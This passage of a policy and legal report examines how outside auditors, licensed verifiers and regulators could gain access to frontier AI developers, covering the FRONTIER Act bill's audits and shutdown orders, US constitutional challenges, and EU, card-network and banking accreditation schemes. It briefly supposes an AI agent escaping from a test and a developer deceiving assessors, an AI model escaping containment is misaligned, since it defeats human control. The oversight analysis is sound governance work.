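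The bill is being rewritten. Trahan published an outline of the changes on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers. The July text is therefore unlikely to become law as it stands, though the next version will probably keep much of its structure.

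The bill covers developers of models above the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and adds duties as developers grow. It defines a large frontier developer as one that has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. This definition would include a heavily funded laboratory with hardly any customers, which the Illinois revenue test would exclude.

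Such a company would need an annual audit, and much of the wording matches Illinois's, including the rules on financial interests and the power to restrict note-taking. But the auditor would have timely access to "all materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the work. That wording would make it hard for Larkfield to refuse an interview or claim that a live model is not "material". The audit is slightly narrower, since it covers only compliance with the developer's framework. But the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so Larkfield could not satisfy its auditor by promising almost nothing.

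The bill also deals better with developers that refuse access. Any breach of the section, which includes the access clause, could cost up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. If Larkfield withheld its test results for 30 days, it could owe $30 million, ten times the highest penalty in Illinois for a single violation. The auditor still could not sue, but the U.S. Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction ordering Larkfield to comply, as could state attorneys general who had opted in to the scheme. Larkfield would also have to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of any audit report that it had published with redactions.

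### Licensed verifiers

The bill would require very large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed IVO for a second examination. These are companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over 36 months. California uses the same name for these organizations but does not require developers to hire one.

The auditor checks whether Larkfield kept its promises, while the IVO judges whether the promises and safeguards are good enough. To meet the IVO's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This standard is sensible but very hard to measure. The bill lets IVOs choose their methods, which they must describe when they apply for a licence. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the licences after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI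 industry.

The IVO would work continuously and report at least every six months. Larkfield would have to give it timely access, on request, to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems. Larkfield could impose security conditions only if they were reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect confidential business information. The IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on its access. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

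The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and Larkfield at the same time, so Larkfield could not negotiate over the wording before the government saw it. Larkfield would publish a redacted version, and the Under Secretary could review redactions that other officials thought too broad.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with audits from 2028 | Bill | Bill |
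| Size of developer | Revenue above $500 million in the last calendar year | Revenue above $50 million and $1 billion of AI spending in 36 months | Revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion of AI spending in 36 months |
| Question | Did it comply with section 10, including its own framework? | Did it follow its own framework? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary | Materials, records, staff and systems | The same, unredacted and on request |
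| Official who receives the full report | None as of right | Under Secretary | Under Secretary, at the same time as the developer |
| Penalty for refusing access | Not named; at most $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million a day, and an injunction | Up to $1 million a day, and an injunction |

Larkfield would still choose and pay its IVO, which gives competing IVOs a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and Larkfield had failed to fix it.

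Lawsuits would put hardly any pressure on an IVO. The bill would make a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The only exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Conduct consistent with the IVO's legal obligations would not count as willful misconduct. The bill would protect even a careless IVO, though some immunity is reasonable because no insurer would cover a small nonprofit against a billion-dollar disaster.

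### From a finding to an emergency order

If an IVO determined that a model fell short of the standard in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary, but not the IVO, could then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could also act without a referral, and would not have to act on one.

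The procedure leaves little time. Suppose Larkfield's IVO reaches its conclusion on the morning of 1 March, so it must make the referral by the morning of 4 March. Suppose the Secretary then makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order on 6 March. Larkfield would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait.

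A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, here until 20 April. Larkfield has ten days to ask for a hearing. If it asks on 16 March, the Secretary has until 15 April to hold the hearing and decide. To keep the model restricted, the Secretary must then issue a final order with written findings within five days. A final order issued on 18 April would run for 90 days, until 17 July, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time with new findings.

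Larkfield could not challenge the provisional order in court until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could review the final order, which would stay in force unless the court suspended it. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke the order could face up to ten years in prison. Larkfield's own engineers would carry out the shutdown, since the bill gives neither the IVO nor the Commerce Department the right to enter the servers and do it.

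Federal officials, including the President, could use only this power to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block an attempt to do so by other means. This limit might have prevented an export-control order like the one the government imposed on Anthropic in June, depending on the reasons officials gave.

The bill leaves a large gap when safeguards are inadequate but no disaster is imminent. If the IVO finds this at Larkfield, Larkfield must describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO gives an opinion on whether that is enough. If the IVO says it is not, Larkfield must send the opinion to the Under Secretary, but the bill gives no one the power to make Larkfield follow the recommendations. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, supports the bill but asks for tools to close such gaps "early, rather than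 only once a catastrophe is imminent". Trahan's November outline would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

### What would happen to the state laws

Section 9 of the July text would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A state could argue, however, that a duty it enacted before the federal law is not "new."

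California's auditing laws would be more likely than the Illinois audit to survive Section 9, which protects developers from state obligations. AB 1405 puts its obligations on auditors, and SB 813 does not oblige developers to do anything. A state registry of auditors could therefore survive alongside federal audits.

Trahan's outline would turn section 9 into a floor, leaving more protective state laws in force. But it can be hard to tell which of two audit laws is more protective. The Illinois audit covers more of a developer's duties, while the federal audit opens more of the developer's records and has heavier penalties. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. If the answer were unclear, cautious developers would comply with both laws.

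Section 17 of the Illinois act directs the state's emergency management agency to identify federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to the act, including in their audit requirements. A developer can then comply with the act by following those rules. If it falls short of them, it also violates the act.

### The dispute over mandatory audits

The developers most affected have not opposed audits in principle. OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the negotiations over the Illinois bill, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane described the strategy as "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws set a national standard before Congress acts. When California's two bills became law, OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but said it would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments. These assessments examine the model and its safeguards, so they could be more demanding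 than the Illinois audit, which mostly compares a developer's conduct with its documents. OpenAI also wants one set of rules in place of several.

Companies that help write a rule usually find it easier to accept. This may help explain why the Illinois audit lets developers restrict an auditor's notes and redact the report before the state reads it, though the audit still has some value.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, worries most about differences between states. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued at a December panel that inconsistent rules fall hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a weak objection to audits, because the Illinois act exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less. His wider point about inconsistency is stronger,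 because two states could each require a yearly audit of the same framework under different standards. Equivalence clauses like the one in Illinois would reduce this duplication if other states adopted them.

On the same panel, Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, criticized a proposal to override state laws for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit comes from the larger draft package that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. By Fiefia's reasoning, the July text of the FRONTIER Act is worse because it overrides state audit laws with no end date.

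Some critics think the proposed audits would come too late. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight needs records made at the time of the events and truly independent verification. An accountant can reconstruct a year's trading because the client recorded each payment when it was made, but a developer that decides in a meeting to ignore a worrying test result may leave no record for an auditor to find ten months later. The bill makes developers and IVOs keep assessment reports and the supporting material for five years, but it does not directly require developers to log safety decisions as they make them. The Commerce Department could add that requirement through its rules on frameworks, which would probably help auditors more than further changes to the wording of the access clause.

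Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, expects a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The licensing rules support that accountability, but the immunity from lawsuits undermines it. The duty to hire an IVO would begin only a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with the capacity to do the work, so if no organization qualified, the duty would never start. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report each year on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand. A licensed IVO might need a team the size of METR's at Anthropic for each of several developers, with no members who depend on the industry.

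## Constitutional limits on compelled access in the United States

A developer that objects to a compulsory audit can ask a court to strike down the law that requires it. The developer has four main arguments under the U.S. Constitution: that the access is an unreasonable search, takes trade secrets without payment, gives government power to private people, or forces the company to speak. No court has ruled on any of these arguments in a case about an AI audit.

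The Illinois audit requirement is the obvious target for a constitutional challenge, but it does not begin until 2028 and no developer has publicly challenged it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, while trade groups including NetChoice opposed it. NetChoice has sued over many state internet laws, so it is a more likely plaintiff than either developer. The closest existing case is a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to a California law on training data.

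### Business inspections and warrants

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects business premises as well as homes. In 1975 a federal workplace-safety inspector asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho. The owner turned him away because he had no warrant, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) the Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed one. Such a warrant is much easier to get than a criminal one. The inspector does not have to suspect the firm of anything, and need only show a judge that it was chosen under a general enforcement plan with neutral criteria.

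Inspectors do not need a warrant in "closely regulated" industries if the inspections meet three conditions. *New York v. Burger* (1987) applied these conditions and upheld a police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard that turned up stolen cars. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to enforce the rules. The statute must also limit inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant, for example by restricting the time, place and scope of a visit.

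The Supreme Court narrowed the exception for closely regulated industries in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck the ordinance down because owners had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before being punished. It also declined to treat hotels as closely regulated, noting that in 45 years it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards.

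Frontier AI is a poor candidate to become the fifth closely regulated industry, since California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. The government's best reply comes from *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), on mine inspections. As Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* explains, the Court did not require a long history of supervision in that case, because new industries that pose great hazards would then escape regulation. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court also noted that hotels pose no clear and significant risk to public welfare. The government could argue that a model that helps people make biological weapons does pose such a risk. The argument is reasonable, but a legislature would be unwise to rely on it.

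An agency can send a company a written demand for information, called an administrative subpoena, which the company may challenge before a judge. The Supreme Court approved of that procedure in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Since *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), courts have generally enforced such demands if the agency has authority to make them, the demand is reasonably definite and the information is relevant.

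Suppose a federal inspector arrives at Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, with a storage drive and a statute that makes it an offence to refuse her the weights of an unreleased model. Larkfield could refuse and would probably win under *Patel*. If she came back with a subpoena, Larkfield would have a harder case, because the weights are relevant to almost any question about the model. Its best argument would be that she could run her tests on Larkfield's own servers, whereas a second copy would give thieves another place to steal the model from, and a theft could not be undone. A judge might well order test access instead. No court has decided how these rules apply to model weights.

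Customers may have their own rights in the data an inspector reads. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines laws that would require companies that rent out computing power to give the government access to data about AI development. It finds significant constitutional concerns where this requires access to encrypted user data. An inspector can avoid most of this problem by requesting test results and not customers' conversations.

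### When a private auditor acts for the state

American audit laws mostly give access to private auditors, and the Fourth Amendment binds only the government and people who act for it. The leading case on when a private party acts for the government is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railroads to test crews' blood and urine after serious accidents and permitted other tests. The Supreme Court treated even the permitted tests as government searches, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them, made clear that it wanted them and given itself a right to the results.

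An Illinois auditor looks private by that measure. Larkfield would choose the firm and set the security conditions, and the state has no express right to the unredacted report. According to DLA Piper, the developer must keep that report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. The Attorney General might therefore demand it later, but Larkfield could contest that demand separately. Illinois could also point out that courts do not generally treat accountants who audit listed companies under securities law as government searchers.

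A federally licensed verifier under the proposed FRONTIER Act would be harder to call private. It would see unredacted records on request, send its full report to a federal official and refer imminent dangers to the Secretary of Commerce. Larkfield could argue that this verifier is effectively a government inspector. If so, *Patel* would entitle the company to object to a demand before the bill's daily penalties began. The argument is strong enough that Congress ought to address it in the bill, perhaps by pausing the penalties while a judge hears a prompt objection. Larkfield could then contest particular demands but would still have to accept verification.

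### Trade secrets and the duty to pay

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Trade secrets can count as such property under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), according to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI.

Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confidential data to register its products. Until 1972 the statute did not address what the agency could disclose. From 1972 to 1978 it guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets, and after 1978 it allowed the agency to publish health, safety and environmental data. The Supreme Court held that disclosure could be a taking only for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, because only then had the government promised confidentiality. A company that submitted data after 1978 knew the terms and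 accepted them in exchange for the right to sell its products.

In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this reasoning to an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to explain large price increases to the state. The state may publish even trade secrets if the public interest requires it. By the end of 2023 manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, and Oregon had published none of them. The court weighed the companies' reasonable expectations, the economic impact and the character of the government's action, and held that the law was not a taking on its face. It reasoned that drug makers knew their industry was heavily regulated and could stop selling in Oregon if they valued secrecy more than that market.

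In an AI audit, redaction removes most of the developer's takings claim. If Larkfield may cut its trade secrets before publication, the public never sees them. Letting an auditor read the files on Larkfield's premises under a duty of confidentiality does not destroy the secrets either, because trade secret law lets owners share them in confidence. The remaining risks are a leak and a dispute if an official overrules a redaction. Under *Monsanto*, a statute that promises to protect redacted material strengthens a later claim for compensation, so legislators who want officials to be able to override redactions should say so before the developer hands anything over.

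Larkfield's best argument would be that the audit requirement is not a fair exchange. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that could justify taking part of a farmer's crop, and distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous pesticides. PhRMA (2026), the drug makers' association, asked the Supreme Court to review the Oregon ruling, which it interpreted to mean that a manufacturer can never win such a claim. Larkfield also might not escape the audit by leaving the Illinois market, because the state's definition of a covered developer depends on training and revenue. No court has decided the question, but one would probably find that the most capable models resemble pesticides more than raisins.

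xAI has already tried the takings argument against California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. In the motion that Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes, the company called the statute a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime". District Judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets. But xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. An auditor's report on Larkfield's safeguards would contain more specific secrets, so Larkfield might do better, provided it was willing to describe them to a judge under seal.

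Even a successful takings claim would seldom stop an audit, because the Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that an owner who can sue for compensation afterwards cannot normally get an injunction against the taking.

A separate rule covers physical entry. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken growers' property by letting union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Larkfield could make the same argument about auditors who spend months in its offices. But the Court exempted reasonable health and safety inspections, and Larkfield, unlike the growers, chooses who comes in.

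### Private verifiers and public power

The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) states that government may use private bodies only if they work under an agency with real authority over them. This rule would apply if Congress gave a private body a role in shutting down a model. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their miners set wages and hours for everybody else in a district. Its main objection was that the private parties might have interests adverse to those of the people they governed. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised scheme in which producers only proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

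*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) made the test easier to pass. A private nonprofit calculates figures that determine what telephone companies pay into a federal fund, and critics said the Federal Communications Commission rubber-stamped them. The Court replied that it is enough if the private body's recommendations cannot take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

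The timing of government review matters most when a private regulator can do immediate harm. FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), tried to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that Alpine would probably win its claim that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business at once, and a later review might not have saved it. The court let the rest of FINRA's proceeding continue.

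That case would matter under the FRONTIER Act because the trial court reviewing final shutdown orders must follow the same appeals court. The bill fits the ruling well because it leaves the decision to suspend a model to the Secretary of Commerce. A law that barred Larkfield from releasing any model until a private verifier had certified it would be much more vulnerable. Hill (2023) traces the "private veto" cases that Larkfield would cite against such a law, including *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made a home for the elderly depend on the neighbours' consent.

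Larkfield's best remaining argument draws on a disagreement between two appeals courts about horse racing. A private authority enforces national rules on doping and track safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit held this enforcement unconstitutional because the authority opens investigations, imposes fines and sues without asking the FTC first. It found later review insufficient, partly because people under investigation may settle before any review. The Sixth Circuit upheld the arrangement, at least against a challenge to the whole statute, because the FTC can review each sanction and could write rules to control investigations. Petitions for Supreme Court review were pending in September 2026.

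Larkfield could use the Fifth Circuit's reasoning to object that a verifier demands files and interviews on its own initiative, backed by heavy penalties. But a verifier can neither fine Larkfield nor take it to court, and federal officials license verifiers and can revoke their licences. This reply would probably succeed, though requiring an official to approve any demand that Larkfield contested would be safer. Verifiers are also independent of the industry, unlike the coal producers in *Carter Coal*.

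Some scholars doubt that there is much of a doctrine against delegating government power to private parties. Volokh (2024) distinguishes several rules against delegation and argues that none of them flatly forbids giving power to private parties. Federal separation-of-powers rules do not bind states, so a challenge to private auditors under the Illinois or California laws would have to rely mainly on due process, the guarantee of fair treatment by government.

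The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the President, a court or the head of a department to appoint anyone who holds a continuing office and exercises significant federal authority. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA's examiners and enforcers exercise such authority without a proper appointment, and that an AI regulator modeled on FINRA would have the same defect. Morgan wrote the paper for the Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for limited government.

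Freedman, writing for Fathom, replies in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one* that verifiers would only measure and assess, like financial auditors, and that "the coercive choices stay with the government". Morgan is partly discussing a different kind of body, one that writes binding rules and punishes its members, which the FRONTIER Act's verifiers could not do. But Freedman's distinction between measuring and deciding is less clear when the law requires the verifier to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No court has considered whether a private body may make that judgment if an official makes the final decision.

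### Publishing an auditor's findings

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it covers companies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that a court might apply to a disclosure law:

- Under strict scrutiny, the usual standard for compelled messages, the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
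- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- Under the most lenient standard, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require factual and uncontroversial statements if the duty is reasonable and not unduly burdensome.

Judge Bernal treated the training-data summary in xAI's case as commercial speech because it helps people choose between models, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. He thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but not the likelihood of success it needed for an injunction, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). xAI appealed. At the hearing on 18 November, the Ninth Circuit panel seemed sceptical of the company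 and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins (2026), *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The panel has not yet ruled.

A victory for California would only partly help Illinois. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares the training-data summary to an ingredient label. An audit report is more like the hygiene grade that some cities make restaurants display, since it contains someone else's opinion of the business. Larkfield would cite *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), in which the Supreme Court stopped California from making a utility include a critic's newsletter in its billing envelopes. It could also cite a 2015 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which struck down a requirement that companies state on their websites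 that products had "not been found to be" free of minerals that finance war in central Africa.

Illinois would answer that listed companies publish their auditors' opinions every year, and that Larkfield remains free to post a rebuttal beside the report. The state also has the stronger argument where the report covers facts. Whether Larkfield ran the tests its own framework promised is mostly a factual question, and customers may reasonably want to know the answer. The FRONTIER Act's verification report is more vulnerable to challenge because it must assess whether safeguards are adequate, which experts dispute. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts and avoid contested judgments. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, because it required businesses to give opinions on a contested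 subject. Those reports went to the state in confidence, so confidentiality does not guarantee that a reporting requirement will survive a constitutional challenge.

An order that follows an audit raises a different problem from the audit itself, because an auditor's report leaves the model unchanged, while an order can require changes to its output or stop it entirely by withdrawing the model. In its second lawsuit, filed in April 2026, xAI alleges that Colorado's AI law would make it change what its chatbot says (Baker Botts, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026)). Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a study of licensing and of secrecy rules for research, think that the First Amendment may give a model's algorithms or outputs some protection. No court has decided how much protection they would have against an emergency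 shutdown.

A state can greatly reduce the First Amendment risk of disclosing audit findings by publishing them itself. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made fundraisers tell donors how much of the money reached charity, but suggested that the state could collect the same figures and publish them. The Ninth Circuit relied on that passage when it upheld Oregon's drug-price law. Illinois already receives a redacted copy of each audit report, so if a court struck down the developer's duty to post it online, the legislature could have the state's emergency management agency post it instead.

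## Accreditation and licensing of auditors and responders

A law that gives outsiders access to a developer's files has to specify who qualifies, and it usually requires some proof of fitness. One such proof is accreditation, in which a recognized body examines a firm, attests that it meets a published standard, and can later withdraw the attestation. A licence is stricter, because nobody may do the licensed work without one. For example, verifiers under the proposed FRONTIER Act would need a licence, whereas experts on the European Commission's list only have to meet the Commission's criteria.

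The European Union has regulated accreditation since 2008. Each member state appoints a single national body to check laboratories, inspectors and certifiers, and that body may not run the service for profit. The United Kingdom has a similar body, UKAS, while several private bodies compete in the United States.

Accreditation gives an auditor or responder access only where a statute or contract requires the company to admit someone accredited. Product safety, card payments and banking all have such rules.

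### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

Of these, EU product law gives outsiders the strongest legal basis. It relies on notified bodies, mostly private firms that a member state designates to check certain products before sale. The practice is older than the EU. After a steam boiler exploded at a Mannheim brewery in 1865, local boiler owners formed an association to inspect their boilers. Similar associations elsewhere in Germany grew into the TÜV companies, which are among Europe's best-known notified bodies today.

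Under the AI Act, a firm that wants to become a notified body applies to the authority in its own member state. It lists the types of AI system it wants to assess and attaches its accreditation certificate, if it has one. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object to a firm with an accreditation certificate, and two months if the firm relied on other evidence. Accreditation therefore speeds up designation, but the Act does not require it.

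The firm must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of that provider's competitors, and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take a direct part in designing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and the firm may not sell consultancy that would compromise its judgment. It must carry liability insurance unless the member state assumes the liability. The FRONTIER Act would instead shield verifiers from most lawsuits. Requiring insurance is fairer to people harmed by a careless assessment, but it favours large inspection companies over small nonprofits.

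Few AI systems will need a notified body. The Act lets providers assess most high-risk systems themselves, including those for hiring, credit and education. A notified body must assess biometric systems, such as software that recognizes faces in a crowd, if the provider has not fully applied the official technical standards or if none exist. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority does the notified body's job. Notified bodies also check AI in products that already need an outside assessment under other EU laws, such as many medical devices.

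The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 postponed the rules for both groups. The rules for biometric and other stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products were moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Firms have been able to seek designation since August 2025, so they have an unusually long time to prepare, but they can expect little paid work.

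Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, builds a camera system that picks out banned fans at football grounds, and does not follow the standards in full. It chooses a notified body and pays for the assessment. Annex VII of the Act then gives the assessors access in stages:

1. They examine the technical documentation, which covers the system's design, data and tests.
2. Where relevant, they get full access to the data sets that Larkfield used for training, validation and testing, but only as far as their task requires. This access can be remote.
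3. They may ask for further evidence or tests. If Larkfield's own tests do not satisfy them, they must run adequate tests themselves.
4. They can have access to the model, including its relevant parameters, only if they have exhausted every other reasonable means of checking the system and have given reasons for the request.

Larkfield must also let them into the premises where it designs, develops and tests the system, and they return for periodic audits after approval.

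The assessors cannot force any of this, but if Larkfield does not cooperate, they refuse the certificate it needs to sell the system in the EU. That is a better incentive than most fines, since the company bears the cost of every week it delays. Larkfield could approach another notified body, but notified bodies must tell one another about the certificates they refuse. Giving a notified body misleading information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

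Annex VII protects trade secrets by leaving access to a model's internals until last, but this order works less well when the provider is dishonest. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer that passed off one response as another. Assessors whom a provider has already deceived will see no reason to ask for that access.

Assessment based on documents has already failed with medical devices. TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that filled breast implants with industrial silicone and hid this from its inspectors. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that TÜV Rheinland, as the notified body, had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test implants or examine PIP's business records, although it had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. French appeal courts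 later found TÜV Rheinland negligent in some of the cases women brought. The AI Act gives assessors broader rights to inspect, but they must still choose to use those rights against a client who pays them.

### Investigators whom card networks require

Visa and Mastercard have no legal power over shops, but they can use contracts to make a shop open its computers to an accredited investigator. A shop that accepts cards signs an agreement with a bank. The bank has agreed to follow the networks' rules, and its agreement with the shop requires the shop to follow them too.

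When card data appears to have been stolen, the card networks can require the merchant to hire a PCI forensic investigator. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the networks founded, qualifies the firms and publishes a list of them. The merchant chooses a firm from the list, contracts with it and pays for the work. But the investigator also reports to the networks and the merchant's bank, and under the scheme's rules, the investigator is expected to decide the scope of the investigation.

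No law compels a merchant to agree, but if it refuses, its bank can charge it penalties or stop processing its card payments. Few shops would survive the loss of card payments. Cooperating can also be expensive. After a breach at Genesco, an American retailer of shoes and hats, Visa charged the company's banks about $13 million, which the banks collected from Genesco. Genesco sued Visa over the money in 2013.

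This arrangement also explains why Target, after its own breach, had a separate team of investigators work for its lawyers. The other team was investigating for the card companies, so Target could hardly keep that work confidential.

Most accreditation of incident responders is not backed by a contract that requires companies to use accredited firms. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, lists response firms that it has assessed, but a company with an intruder in its network may hire any firm it likes, or none. Even payment card investigators, who do have such contracts behind them, have limited authority. They establish how the thieves got in, which cards were exposed and whether the breach is contained, but the merchant remains responsible for repairs.

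Nobody has built a comparable scheme for AI developers, though cloud companies, insurers and large customers probably have enough bargaining power to start one. A cloud company could require Larkfield by contract to hire a listed investigator if one of its agents escapes from a test. This would need no legislation and would raise few of the constitutional questions a government order raises. But such a scheme would serve whoever wrote the contract. Card networks mainly want to know who should pay for the fraud, and they do not publish the investigators' reports. A victim outside the contract, as Hugging Face was, would have no right to the findings.

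### Red teams at European banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, covers the risky work of testing live systems. Supervisors select the firms that matter most, and each must undergo threat-led penetration testing at least once every three years. In such a test, a red team imitates the methods of real attackers, usually without the knowledge of the staff who defend the network. The firm proposes the scope, and the supervisor must validate it.

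The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets requirements for testers who carry out simulated attacks on banks. They must be highly reputable and have proven expertise in red teaming and in threat intelligence, the study of how particular attackers work. They must have professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence, and must either be certified by an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct. Detailed rules from 2025 also require references from earlier jobs and a minimum number of years of experience. Firms may use their own staff for some tests but must use outside testers for every third one, and the largest banks must always use outside testers.

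DORA requires the bank to carry out the test, and the supervisor can penalize it for not doing so, but even a qualified tester needs the bank's signed authorization to break into its systems.

DORA addresses systems with several owners, which AI audit laws mostly do not. Because banks depend on outside technology suppliers, DORA requires any contract for a critical function to oblige the supplier to participate and cooperate fully in the bank's threat-led tests. If a test might disrupt the supplier's other customers, one outside team can run a joint test for several banks.

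DORA's testing rules could reach an AI developer sooner than any AI law does. Suppose a German bank runs its fraud checks on Larkfield's model, and the supervisor agrees that the checks support a critical function. Larkfield's contract with the bank must then require it to cooperate with testing, and a red team that meets DORA's criteria could attack the part of Larkfield's live service that the bank relies on. Larkfield would have to admit the testers or lose the customer. The test would provide little evidence about whether the model could help someone make a weapon, since the supervisor is concerned with the bank's resilience.

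### Standards for people who check AI developers

The standards written for AI so far are weaker on access. The most formal is ISO/IEC 42006:2025, an international standard published in July 2025. It sets requirements for the firms that certify developers, not for the developers themselves. Those firms certify developers under an earlier standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organization uses to manage its AI.

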